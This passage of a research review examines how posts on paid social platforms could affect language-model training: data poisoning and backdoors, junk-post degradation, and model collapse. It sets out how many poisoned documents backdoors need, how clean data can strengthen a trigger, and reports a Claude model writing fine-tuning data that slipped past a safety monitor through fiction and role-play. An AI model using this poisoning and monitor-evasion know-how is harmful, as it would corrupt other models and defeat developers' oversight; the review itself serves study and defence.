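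The number of passages was large, however. With roughly 50 text tokens per passage, 0.001 percent of the largest model's corpus is about 10,000 passages, and 0.1 percent is about a million. Each experiment used only 40 different passages, so each one must have appeared about 260 times at the lower rate and 26,000 times at the higher one. Getting 10,000 comments into a corpus would take 40 times as much posting as getting in 250.

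The attack worked better in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, where product preferences survived both fine-tuning and DPO in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two teams used different fine-tuning data, and Zhang and colleagues' models were trained on more poison, about 100 million text tokens compared with at most 52 million. Either difference might explain the disagreement, so it is too early to say that instruction tuning reliably removes planted opinions.

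### Why a trigger and an opinion may behave differently

A good trigger is a string that almost never appears in ordinary text, so only the poisoned documents teach the model what follows it. Adding a billion clean documents doesn't teach the model to continue the trigger differently, because none of them contains it. This is probably why corpus size mattered so little in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

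Poisoned documents that promote an opinion usually compete with other text on the same subject. A web corpus contains reviews, forum arguments and news about Citroën and Renault, all of which affect how a model compares them. Instruction tuning adds competition because it trains the model to answer ordinary questions in a balanced way, including questions much like the ones the attacker cares about. It has no similar effect on a trigger that none of its examples include.

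By this reasoning, the poison's effect depends on how much other text exists about the subject, not on whether the poison technically counts as a backdoor. The name of a coin launched last week appears almost nowhere else. If its promoters write most of the text about it, the name could work much like a rare trigger, and people asking a chatbot about the coin would type it without any prompting from the attacker. None of these studies tested an invented brand or a new coin in pretraining, so this is an inference. Instruction tuning might also make a model cautious about recommending any investment, which would offset some of the praise even for an unknown coin.

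### When clean data makes a backdoor stronger

Souly and colleagues found that clean data made little difference to a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where clean data helped the attacker. Their poisoned examples had almost no effect alone but created a backdoor once the researchers added similar clean ones.

In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues told a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up traits from another model's seemingly unrelated output if both began as copies of the same model. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on 5,000 of these lists and asked it ordinary questions containing Michael's name.

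The copy never answered in German. After 100,000 number lists written for other users without the German instruction were added, it answered Michael in German 72 percent of the time and everyone else in English. Longer training didn't explain the difference, because repeating the poisoned lists for the same number of steps had no effect. Even twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German in at most 4 percent of answers.

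Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that the poisoned lists always combine two things, a request for numbers and the name Michael, so the model can't tell which one goes with German. It links German mainly to the number task, which is the easier link to learn and has no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without German, leaving the name as the better explanation. The researchers express the idea in a simple formula:

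strength = 1 ÷ (1 + *c* ÷ *p* + *c* ÷ (*a* + *q* × *n*))

Here *p* is the number of poisoned examples, *n* is the number of clean ones, and *q* is how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises it to 0.76 if they closely match the poisoned task, but leaves it at 0.03 if they are unrelated.

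The formula also implies that clean data can't make up for too little poison. With 250 poisoned examples and the same 100,000 clean ones, the strength is only 0.14. In the experiment, Qwen3-8B began to learn the backdoor at about 500 poisoned examples.

An attacker on a posting platform couldn't count on using the same base model as the developer, but the attack in another experiment doesn't require that. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which someone named Michael asks for a bird and gets an obsolete name from an 1838 book. The model then answered 8.1 percent of Michael's general questions in a 19th-century style. Adding 20,000 examples in which other people get bird names still in use raised this to 71.9 percent.

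These results come from fine-tuning small models. Clarke and colleagues didn't test pretraining, and the effect may not carry over to it. When poison was so sparse that the average batch contained less than one poisoned example, adding more clean data did weaken the backdoor. A few hundred posts in a web corpus would be much sparser than that.

The finding matters more to a developer who builds a fine-tuning set from several sources. Suppose the developer trains a small model on one platform's question-and-answer threads as a test, sees nothing wrong, and then mixes them with similar threads from elsewhere. If the first platform's threads share a username, tag or template that the others lack, that feature could become a trigger only after the threads are mixed. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features first. This would be easy with posts copied from a node, but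 they haven't tested whether it works.

### Poison that filters catch and poison they miss

None of these training experiments tested whether a quality filter would have removed the poisoned documents, and some of the most effective ones are also the easiest to spot.

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) designed text that made a model learn a secret response to a secret prompt, even though neither appeared in the corpus. They wanted to help dataset owners prove that someone had trained a model on their data. The method worked in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters when less than 0.005 percent of the text tokens were poisoned, and it didn't noticeably affect ordinary test scores.

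The poisoned text was a jumble of unrelated words, however, and a standard quality classifier rated all of it low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues conclude that a developer could easily filter it out. They don't report how much ordinary text the developer would lose by using the same classifier.

The same problem probably applies to Souly and colleagues' gibberish documents, because about half or more of their text is random and Graf and colleagues' rewriting test removed nearly all poison of this kind. The documents that switch from English to German are harder to judge, since both halves are readable and a web corpus contains many bilingual pages.

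Poisoned documents are harder to filter out when they are well written. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, instructed a Claude model to write fine-tuning data that would pass a monitor similar to the ones Anthropic uses and make a small research model misbehave. Claude could test its data against the monitor and, given enough attempts, it succeeded, mostly by hiding the misbehaviour in fiction and role-play. An outside attacker wouldn't normally have access to the developer's monitor, but builders of open corpora publish their filters, so anyone can test a post against those before publishing it.

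### A few hundred posts on a paid platform

A platform's small share of a corpus is much less reassuring if the success of an attack depends on the number of poisoned documents. Steemit and Hive each supply only a tiny part of Common Crawl, but that part is far larger than 250 documents. A developer who ignores a platform because it is too small to affect the model would be relying on the older assumption that success depends on the poisoned share of the corpus.

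On a platform that pays for posts, some poisoned posts might even earn the attacker money. Sybil accounts would help the attacker avoid attention but aren't necessary, because the results of the experiments depend on the number of documents, not the number of apparent authors.

Developers who repeat pages with high quality scores, as in the Olmo 3 example, could unintentionally help attackers. If seven copies of a page worked as well as seven new documents, an attacker with very well-written poison would need only about 36 documents instead of 250. Repeats probably affect a model less than new documents do, however. Repetition would also matter most for fluent poison, because text that ends in gibberish is unlikely to get a high score.

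Post length could be an obstacle for attackers on some platforms. The poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 text tokens, about as long as a substantial blog post. Steemit authors can easily publish that much, but most messages on Farcaster are replies, which tend to be short. The researchers varied the number of poisoned documents but not their length, so it is unclear whether 250 short replies would have the same effect. If the effect depends on the total amount of text, an attacker would need about 8,400 posts of 50 text tokens each.

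The case for concern is strongest when poisoned posts teach a model to respond unusually to a rare trigger. It is weaker for the promotional posts that payment encourages, because it would take far more of them to change a model, and instruction tuning may remove most of their effect unless hardly anyone else writes about the subject. Large amounts of promotional junk might still lower a model's general quality, even without an attacker.

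None of these studies showed that posts on a public platform had installed a backdoor in a deployed frontier model (one of the most capable current systems). The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, and they said in October 2025 that they had not demonstrated a successful attack from start to finish. Graf and colleagues measured inclusion in a corpus separately from the effect on a model.

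Frontier developers train on far more text, filter it in ways they don't disclose, and do more training after pretraining. The extra text may matter little if the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant at that scale, but the filtering and later training could make attacks much harder. Zhang and colleagues proposed that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs at different poison rates, then check which ones remain in the finished model. Outside researchers can't run that test, but a frontier developer could add it to a training run it had already planned.

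## What low-quality posts do to a model without an attacker

The harm from junk that people post only for money should depend mainly on its share of the training text. It also seems to depend on when in training the junk appears, because the damage reported in experiments is much greater when a finished model is trained further on bad posts than when bad text is mixed into pretraining.

### Training on popular short posts

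In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) took a million public X posts from 2021 to 2023 and defined junk in two ways. The first was based on length and engagement. Junk posts had fewer than 30 text tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes combined, while the comparison posts had more than 100 text tokens and no reactions. The second was based on content, with GPT-4o-mini labelling posts as junk for features such as conspiracy theories, clickbait, and repetitive spam or promotion. Its labels agreed with those of three human annotators 76 percent of the time.

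The researchers then gave four finished models further pretraining on 1.22 million text tokens of these posts, followed by 5,000 examples of how to follow instructions. They varied the share of junk from 0 to 100 percent. One test asked school science questions that the models had to reason through step by step, and another had them find and combine information in long texts. These are the scores out of 100 for junk defined by popularity and length:

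| Model | Test | Before | No junk | 20% junk | 50% junk | All junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | Long text | 93.9 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Reasoning | 88.1 | 88.0 | 87.1 | 85.4 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Long text | 93.3 | 92.9 | 92.2 | 92.0 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | Reasoning | 89.9 | 90.3 | 89.2 | 89.6 | 86.4 |
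| Qwen3 4B | Long text | 95.0 | 94.1 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Reasoning | 43.3 | 38.1 | 37.6 | 35.1 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Long text | 76.8 | 67.8 | 62.4 | 59.7 | 47.6 |

The paper's headline figures come from Llama 3, whose scores fell far more than those of the two Qwen models closest to it in size. Training data that was 20 percent junk made little difference except to the smallest model, whose long-text score fell by 5.4 points.

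Junk defined by content did less harm. It lowered Llama 3's reasoning score from 76.6 to 67.7, but replacing a fifth of the junk with good posts raised it to 77.6. Length and popularity mattered separately. Llama 3 scored 16.6 points lower on reasoning when trained on popular posts of any length instead of ignored ones, and 10 points lower when trained on short posts instead of long ones. Short posts did more harm than popular ones to performance on long texts.

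About three-quarters of Llama 3's wrong answers on the reasoning test contained no reasoning. Training on very short posts is a plausible cause, although the popular short posts caused this failure much more often than short posts in general.

Xing and colleagues also report changes in "personality", but these are less convincing. Llama 3's psychopathy score on a multiple-choice test rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on the junk posts, but it also rose to 39.7 after training on the comparison posts, and Qwen2.5 7B never scored above 3.

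### Junk, or just more training?

Further training on almost anything can make a finished model worse, so Xing and colleagues also trained Llama 3 on the same amount of clean web text from C4 and of randomly chosen X posts.

| Llama 3 8B trained on | Reasoning | Long text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| Clean web text | 66.6 | 90.3 |
| Random X posts | 66.8 | 76.4 |
| Popular short posts | 57.2 | 71.0 |

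Clean web text damaged reasoning as much as random X posts did, and about half as much as the junk. It did little damage to performance on long texts, where random X posts caused about three-quarters of the loss that junk did. The random posts are the more relevant comparison for someone copying a whole platform, because the copy will be mostly ordinary posts.

The damage also depended on the learning rate. At a tenth of the usual rate, the gap on long texts between the models trained on junk posts and those trained on comparison posts shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3. At ten times the usual rate, even the model trained on comparison posts scored only 40.3. Using a larger model helped less. Llama 3 70B lost about 5 points on the science questions when it answered without step-by-step reasoning, compared with 5.9 for the 8B model.

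Later training repaired only part of the damage. The researchers gave the junk-trained Llama 3 up to 50,000 instruction examples, which contained 4.8 times as many text tokens as the junk. Even the best repaired models stayed 17.3 points below the original on reasoning and 9 points below it on long texts, compared with 20 and 22.9 points before the repair. Training on up to 2.4 million tokens of clean web text helped less. Both amounts are tiny by a commercial developer's standards, so the results don't show that the damage is permanent.

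### How similar are paid posts?

Payment by engagement encourages short posts that get quick reactions, the kind Xing and colleagues classed as junk. Farcaster's official payments and Kaito's points on X both depended on engagement, so both gave people a reason to write such posts. Xing and colleagues also defined junk by content, and that definition covers the promotional posts and spam common on platforms that pay.

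But only about 3 percent of the X posts had more than 500 reactions. Most posts written to earn rewards probably get very few reactions, and when one person runs many accounts to collect rewards, some of them may have no real readers. Steemit also differs from X because longer posts there tended to earn more.

The popular posts were also less repetitive than most spam. Exact duplicates made up 5.1 percent of the popular short posts and 14.1 percent of the comparison posts, so duplication doesn't explain the damage. Duplication might add to the damage on a platform full of copied messages, unless the developer removes the duplicates.

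The training text didn't include the number of likes, so popularity can only have mattered through the text of the posts. Xing and colleagues found that the popular short posts were angrier and more negative than the comparison posts, though they don't claim this caused the damage. If bots or bought votes make a post popular, its wording may have little in common with that of posts people chose to share. The researchers tested only posts from X and don't assume that posts from other platforms would have the same effect.

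### How quality falls as bad text increases

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied how the amount of bad text present from the start of training affects a model. They pretrained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing different shares of bad text, then measured the models' perplexity on clean text. A model with a perplexity of 20 is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

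The relative rise in perplexity roughly followed a power law:

(perplexity with bad text ÷ perplexity without it) − 1 ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*

Here *ε* is the share of text tokens that are bad, and *C* and *a* are numbers fitted to the results. The power *a* determines how quickly the damage shrinks as the share of bad text falls.

Halder and colleagues proved that when a smooth model is trained to its optimum, the damage should generally grow with the square of the share of bad text, *ε*. The model is like a ball resting at the bottom of a bowl, where the ball's position represents the model's parameters and its height represents the error on clean text. A little bad text pushes the ball sideways by a distance proportional to *ε*. Because the bowl is almost flat at the bottom, the ball's height rises with the square of that distance. A tiny share of bad text therefore does almost no damage, and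 doubling the share quadruples the damage.

The measured powers weren't whole numbers, and they changed with the model's size and during training. Halder and colleagues propose that this happens because the bowl is extremely flat in many directions, which correspond to rare patterns that the model learns only weakly from clean text. Bad text can push the ball a long way in those directions. With longer training, the model learns more of these patterns, but the bad text also has more time to affect it. The balance between these two effects can produce a fractional power. The researchers present this only as a plausible mechanism because they haven't verified several of its assumptions.

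A simpler effect may also contribute. The poisoned and clean models trained on the same total amount of text, so bad text replaced some of the clean text. That alone should cause a loss roughly proportional to *ε*, with an exponent of 1.

Suppose that 10 percent bad text raises perplexity by 5 percent. This starting point is invented, but it shows how much the power matters:

| Power (*a*) | Rise in perplexity with 1% bad text | Rise with 0.01% bad text |
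|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05% | 0.000005% |
| 1.5 | 0.16% | 0.00016% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.16% |

Based on Steemit's rank, its share of C4 could be 0.01 percent. Even with a power of 0.5, a share of that size would raise a perplexity of 20 to only about 20.03.

However, the law may not hold at such small rates. Halder and colleagues used higher rates than backdoor studies do. In their simplified mathematical model, the exponent can be lower when *ε* is very small, which would make very small rates more harmful than the formula predicts.

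Their bad text was also unlike social media posts. It consisted of chat exchanges in which a fixed string of symbols led to random characters or a switch from English to French. A model can easily learn to treat such text as a separate case. A dull or misleading post looks like ordinary writing, so its effects might spread further.

### Evidence that large models tolerate junk

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that models can do better without a quality filter if they are large enough and train for long enough. They compared a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1 and 50.4 percent of the text. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually predicted ordinary web text and educational text best when trained on the unfiltered sample. A model with 15 million parameters did worse when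 trained on the unfiltered sample than on four of the five filtered versions, and showed no sign of catching up.

Part of the advantage may come simply from having more text. The strictest filter left only about 14 million text tokens, which the models had to repeat many times, so the researchers also tried adding junk to the sample. Documents made of random strings of letters hurt small models, but the harm shrank as the models grew. Real web pages with their words in random order helped a 330-million-parameter model after long training, except in the most extreme mixture, which had eight times as much shuffled text as normal text. Shuffled pages still show which words tend to occur together, such as "France" and "Paris".

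This doesn't mean developers should stop filtering now. Mohri and colleagues estimate that a model trained on an unfiltered 240-trillion-token crawl would beat one trained on a standard filtered version only after about 10^30 arithmetic operations of training, roughly 2,000 times the largest training run they cite.

They also expect false statements to be an exception, since a model that often reads that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn the wrong capital. For a sample of test questions on subjects such as astronomy and genetics, they found at least ten times as many web documents supporting the right answer as contradicting it. The balance could be much worse for a new coin if its promoters write most of the text about it.

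### Bad text can make a model easier to correct

Some bad text may even be useful. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum with many abusive posts. The model trained with 10 percent 4chan text initially produced more toxic text than one trained only on clean text, but it was easier to correct afterwards.

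| Correction method | Toxicity with clean text only | Toxicity with 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instructions in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The scores run from 0 to 100. Steering means adjusting the model's internal activity while it generates text. The 4chan text barely affected the model's ability to predict ordinary text, and a moderate amount slightly improved its general knowledge scores.

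Li and colleagues argue that a model needs enough examples of toxic text to represent toxicity separately from other ideas, so that developers can suppress it without disturbing much else. Adding more than about 10 percent 4chan text made steering less effective, though they expect the best share to vary between models.

By the same reasoning, training a model on plenty of coin promotion might make it easier to train the model later not to write it. Nobody has tested this, and it would help only if developers corrected the behaviour. They routinely train models not to be abusive, but may never check whether a model promotes obscure coins too readily.

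### What strict filters throw away

Strict filtering also removes good text, and more from some sources than others. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) cites research showing that a filter like the one used for GPT-3 favoured writing from wealthier, larger and urban schools. It also cites research, apparently *AboutMe* (2024), which found that the share of websites that filters removed varied by topic and region. *AboutMe* examined ten quality and language filters using website creators' descriptions of themselves.

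Dialects can disappear in the same way. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that African American Language is often underrepresented in open pretraining corpora, and noted that C4's list of banned words removes a disproportionate amount of it. A filter that selects for formal prose could likewise discard a badly spelled but correct Farcaster post about a software fault and keep a polished advertisement.

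*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) recommends using filters mainly to remove bad data at scale, because a small selection of the very best text lacks variety. For a platform that pays for posts, that would mean removing duplicates, reward commands and obvious spam, but keeping ordinary posts, even clumsy ones.

### When a small platform can matter

Ordinary low-quality posts from a platform that supplies 0.01 percent of a corpus probably won't measurably lower the quality of a large general model. A developer might still exclude the platform because of the risk of backdoors.

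The results for Qwen2.5 0.5B and for Mohri and colleagues' smallest model suggest that small models are more vulnerable to junk. But those models were trained on far more of it than a single platform would normally add to a web corpus, so a platform would have to supply a large share of a small model's training data to do similar harm.

Filtering out low-quality text may be worthwhile even in languages with little text online, although useful pages that it removes are harder to replace. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) found that Llama 2 7B performed better after further training on filtered Romanian web text than on unfiltered text. It also found that Romanian web text contains much less about science, and more about finance and business, than English web text does.

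Low-quality posts are most clearly a concern for specialist models trained on cryptocurrency text. C4 contains an estimated 6 to 31 million text tokens from Steemit, at least five times as much text as Xing and colleagues used to damage Llama 3. That is a tiny part of C4, but it would make up 6 to 31 percent of a specialist corpus of 100 million text tokens. Farcaster could supply much more, about 3.3 billion text tokens if its 165 million posts and replies average 20 each, which is only a guess.

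A developer building such a model has good reason to want this text because few other sources discuss the same projects. The developer would also probably start with a finished general model and train it further, as Xing and colleagues did. They point out that the rest of the web then offers less protection, since the new training data may come from a single source or cover a single subject.

Mixing in general text and using a low learning rate should reduce the damage. To measure what remains, the developer could train a second copy of the original model on the same amount of ordinary web text and compare it with the specialist model. A comparison with only the original would also include losses that any further training might cause.

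## Model collapse and machine-written posts

Filtering out junk won't remove machine-written posts that are fluent and correct. The main worry about these posts is model collapse, the gradual loss of accuracy and variety over generations of models. Researchers have produced it many times in experiments, but they disagree about whether it threatens models trained on the web. Much of the disagreement is about whether the old human text stays in the training data.

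### Copying a bell curve

The simplest model that can collapse is a normal distribution, the bell curve that roughly describes people's heights. The first model calculates the mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of *n* real measurements, then draws *n* new numbers from the bell curve with that mean and variance. The next model fits its own curve to only those new numbers and draws *n* more.

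There are two usual ways to estimate the variance. Dividing the sum of squared distances by *n* gives a result that is slightly too low on average, and the shortfall compounds:

expected variance after *k* generations = original variance × (1 − 1/*n*)^*k*

With 100 samples, the expected variance falls by 1 percent per generation. After 100 generations, 37 percent of it is left.

Dividing by *n* − 1 instead corrects this bias, so the expected variance stays constant. But *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) proved that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. The table shows the average variance over many runs and the variance left in a typical (median) run, for *n* = 100.

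| Generations | Dividing by *n*: average | Dividing by *n*: typical run | Dividing by *n* − 1: average | Dividing by *n* − 1: typical run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 100% | 90% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% | 100% | 36% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.004% | 100% | 0.6% |

The average variance across runs differs from the variance in a typical run because the errors multiply. With 100 samples, the estimated variance is typically off by about 14 percent. If it falls by 14 percent and then rises by 14 percent, about 98 percent of the original remains (0.86 × 1.14). The variance therefore drifts down in most runs, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average up.

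More data slows the process. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, showed that the number of generations before the variance collapses grows roughly in proportion to *n*. They also studied a very simple language model that only learns how often each word occurs. If a word appears *λ* times in the original text, its chance of surviving *k* generations is at least

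1 − *e*^(−*λ*/*k*)

After ten generations, this guarantees a 63 percent chance of survival for a word that appeared ten times, but only a 9.5 percent chance for a word that appeared once. A word that appeared 100 times is almost certain to survive. Rare material disappears first, so a test of ordinary writing might not reveal the loss for a long time.

### The experiment that made collapse famous

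Shumailov and colleagues distinguish three sources of error. Statistical approximation error, which the bell curve illustrates, arises because every sample is finite. Functional expressivity error occurs when a model can't represent the data, for instance when a single bell curve has to describe two separate groups. Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, which may not find the best model even with unlimited data.

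To test language models, the researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. This lowered its average perplexity on such text from 115 to 34. The model then read each 64-token block in the training set and generated the next 64 tokens. Its output became the training set for the next generation.

Performance worsened when the researchers kept none of the original text. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) later interpreted the results as showing that perplexity rose at first and then levelled off at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's. When each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original text, the damage was minor.

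The text samples looked worse than the perplexity figures. Given a passage about church towers, the ninth-generation model produced text about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Penalizing repeated phrases didn't help and doubled the perplexity.

The experiment showed that language models can collapse, but it is a poor guide to how fast current ones would. It used OPT-125m, a tiny model by today's standards. It also generated text with beam search, which looks for the most likely continuation and so favours common phrases.

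### Keeping the old text

Old data stays online after a model is trained on it, so *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared training each generation only on new machine-made data with training it on the old and new data together.

Their mathematical example uses linear regression, which predicts a number from several inputs. Each generation's model labels a new batch of *T* examples, with some random noise, for the next generation to learn from. If the new batch replaces the old data, the error in generation *n* is

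error = *σ*²*d* ÷ (*T* − *d* − 1) × *n*

where *σ*² is the variance of the noise and *d* is the number of inputs. If the data accumulate, the error is

error = *σ*²*d* ÷ (*T* − *d* − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

The batch added in generation *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the data, so it adds a term of 1/*i*² to the sum in brackets once the error is squared. That sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, so the error stays below that multiple of the first model's error however many generations follow.

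The next table uses noise with a variance of 1, ten inputs and 111 examples per batch. For comparison, it also includes a case where the dataset grows but is entirely machine-made and a case where every new batch is real.

| Generation | Old data replaced | Machine-made only, growing | Old data kept | Real data only, growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.009 |
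| 100 | 10 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.0009 |

Keeping the old data stops the error from growing without limit, but the hundredth model is still worse than the first, even though it trains on a hundred times as much data. If all that data had been real, its error would have been more than 99 percent lower than the first model's.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast when they pretrained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. Error on the original stories rose when generated stories replaced them, and stayed level or fell when the researchers added generated stories to the originals. With replacement, error rose faster when the stories were sampled less randomly, which suggests that beam search may have worsened the earlier results. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment tested whether models drift from their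 starting data rather than the effect of losing human writing.

Their image experiment was less reassuring. A model trained on faces slowly got worse even when the old photographs were kept. It still varied major features such as gender but no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses.

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, proved that the bell curve keeps most of its variance when data accumulate. With 100 samples per generation, the expected variance settles at 98.4 percent of the original. They also fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, on instruction data. Those models, too, got worse when new data replaced the old, but not when data accumulated.

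### Can a 1 percent share stop progress?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, asked a different question. Instead of following many generations, they mixed real and synthetic data once and studied what happened as the dataset grew. For a large dataset, the error in their regression model is approximately

error ≈ *σ*²*d* ÷ *n* + *p*²*c*²

Here *n* is the total number of examples, *p* is the synthetic share and *c*² measures how far the synthetic answers are from the real ones. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error can't fall below *p*²*c*² unless the synthetic share shrinks or the synthetic answers improve.

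With 100 inputs and both *σ*² and *c*² set to 1, the errors are roughly as follows.

| Examples | No synthetic data | 1% synthetic | 10% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| 100 million | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

A 1 percent share eventually stops progress, as Dohmatob and colleagues argue, but in this example only after the error has become very small. At 10 percent, the minimum error is a hundred times higher. The damage grows with the square of the share, as it did in Halder and colleagues' simplest model of bad text. The results agree because Dohmatob and colleagues count any data that differ from the real distribution as synthetic, which would include misleading posts by people.

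This result is consistent with the one about accumulation, because an error can stay bounded without shrinking, as it does in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' regression. The practical disagreement is about *c*², since a developer who trains on good machine-written text may never notice the limit.

Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on stories, some written by a large model and some by a smaller GPT-2 imitating it. Moderate amounts of the imitations slowed improvement. The researchers expected improvement to plateau eventually but didn't demonstrate this for language. When they trained only on the imitations, deeper models did better than shallower ones on smaller datasets but worse on very large ones. Mohri and colleagues' finding that large models cope better with junk may therefore not extend to machine-written text.

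### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Schaeffer and colleagues examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Some researchers use the term for a catastrophic rise in error, some for any rise, and others for a rise without limit. It can also mean that variety shrinks to nothing, rare cases vanish, distinct groups blur together, or a model produces things unlike any real data. The eighth definition is that extra data no longer improves a model at the usual rate.

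These differences have led researchers to disagree over the same evidence. In one image experiment, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in error for models trained on the web, because old data remain available and developers keep improving their filters. They do expect models to lose some rare material, though they can't say how much or how fast. They leave open whether machine-written text will change how quickly models improve with more data.

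This reading is sensible but not independent, because Schaeffer worked on both accumulation studies. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still warns that even a small synthetic share can cause collapse. That is true under the strictest definitions, but collapse in that sense is little evidence of whether users would notice.

### Training on text that someone has checked

Developers usually discard bad examples before training on machine output, and this can turn a loss in accuracy into a gain. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a model trained on 10 million unchecked synthetic examples did worse than the model that generated them, which had trained on only 200,000 examples. When a perfect checker chose the examples, accuracy nearly doubled.

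Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied imperfect checkers of synthetic data. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then repeatedly retrained it on its own output. After 40 rounds without checking, the digits had badly deteriorated. When an outside checker rejected poor examples, the digits looked about as good as those from a generator trained on all 60,000 images in the collection. This improvement was possible because the checker supplied information that the generator lacked.

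In the long run, however, the model's estimate moves to the checker's estimate. Suppose the right answer is 10 and the checker's estimate is 10.5. A model that starts at 12 will improve as it moves towards 10.5, but one that starts at 10.2 will get worse. Yi and colleagues proved that in their regression model a stricter checker changes the speed of this process but not where it ends. Their experiments also included a small language model that summarised news articles.

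*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a checked set of synthetic examples beat the full set of human-written ones in some settings. In *Escaping Collapse*, Amin et al. (2025) got better results by focusing the checks on the hardest examples. *It's All Training* (2026) proposes a recipe for training language models entirely on synthetic data. However, *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) describes collapse in code models that learn from their own output, so having a model check its own work may not be enough.

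Votes on a platform could act as an outside check on machine-written posts. If Yi and colleagues are right, a model repeatedly trained on the winning posts would move towards whatever voters reward. On Steemit, that could include whatever people had paid to promote. Yi and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that always selecting for the highest reward eventually destroys variety, so even honest votes could make a model's output less varied if a builder relied on them alone.

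### A record that only grows

Steemit and Hive resemble the accumulation experiments because they add new posts to a permanent record of old ones. Farcaster is only a partial match because it drops some old posts. On a platform with a permanent record, the share of human text can fall even though the amount never does, and rewards may speed up this decline by paying for posts that a chatbot can write for almost nothing.

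Suppose a platform had 70 million human posts by the end of 2022 and has gained another 10 million each year since. These numbers are invented.

| At the end of 2026 | Machines add 10 million posts a year | Machines add 10 million in 2023, then triple each year |
|---|---|---|
| Human posts | 110 million | 110 million |
| Machine-written posts | 40 million | 400 million |
| Machine-written share of the whole record | 27% | 78% |
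| Machine-written share of posts from 2026 | 50% | 96% |

Some of the reassuring proofs don't cover the right-hand column, where machine output triples every year. Schaeffer and colleagues note that, in some cases, the error is guaranteed to stay bounded only if machine output grows no faster than linearly.

A builder's choice of posts from the record matters as much as the record's contents. Someone who trains only on the newest posts, perhaps to keep up with new coins, comes close to replacing the old data. Kazdan and colleagues found that when models trained on a random sample of fixed size, error grew faster than when they trained on everything but more slowly than under replacement, and it usually levelled off. In the right-hand column, a random sample of 10 million posts would contain about 2.2 million human ones. The builder could raise that number by deliberately taking more of the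 older posts.

The feedback loop on a small platform is also weaker than in the experiments. People who farm rewards mostly use general chatbots, and one platform's posts are too small a part of those chatbots' training data to change what later versions write. Collapse over repeated generations of models would therefore have to happen across the whole web. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) considers this wider problem, in which models from different developers unintentionally train on each other's outputs.

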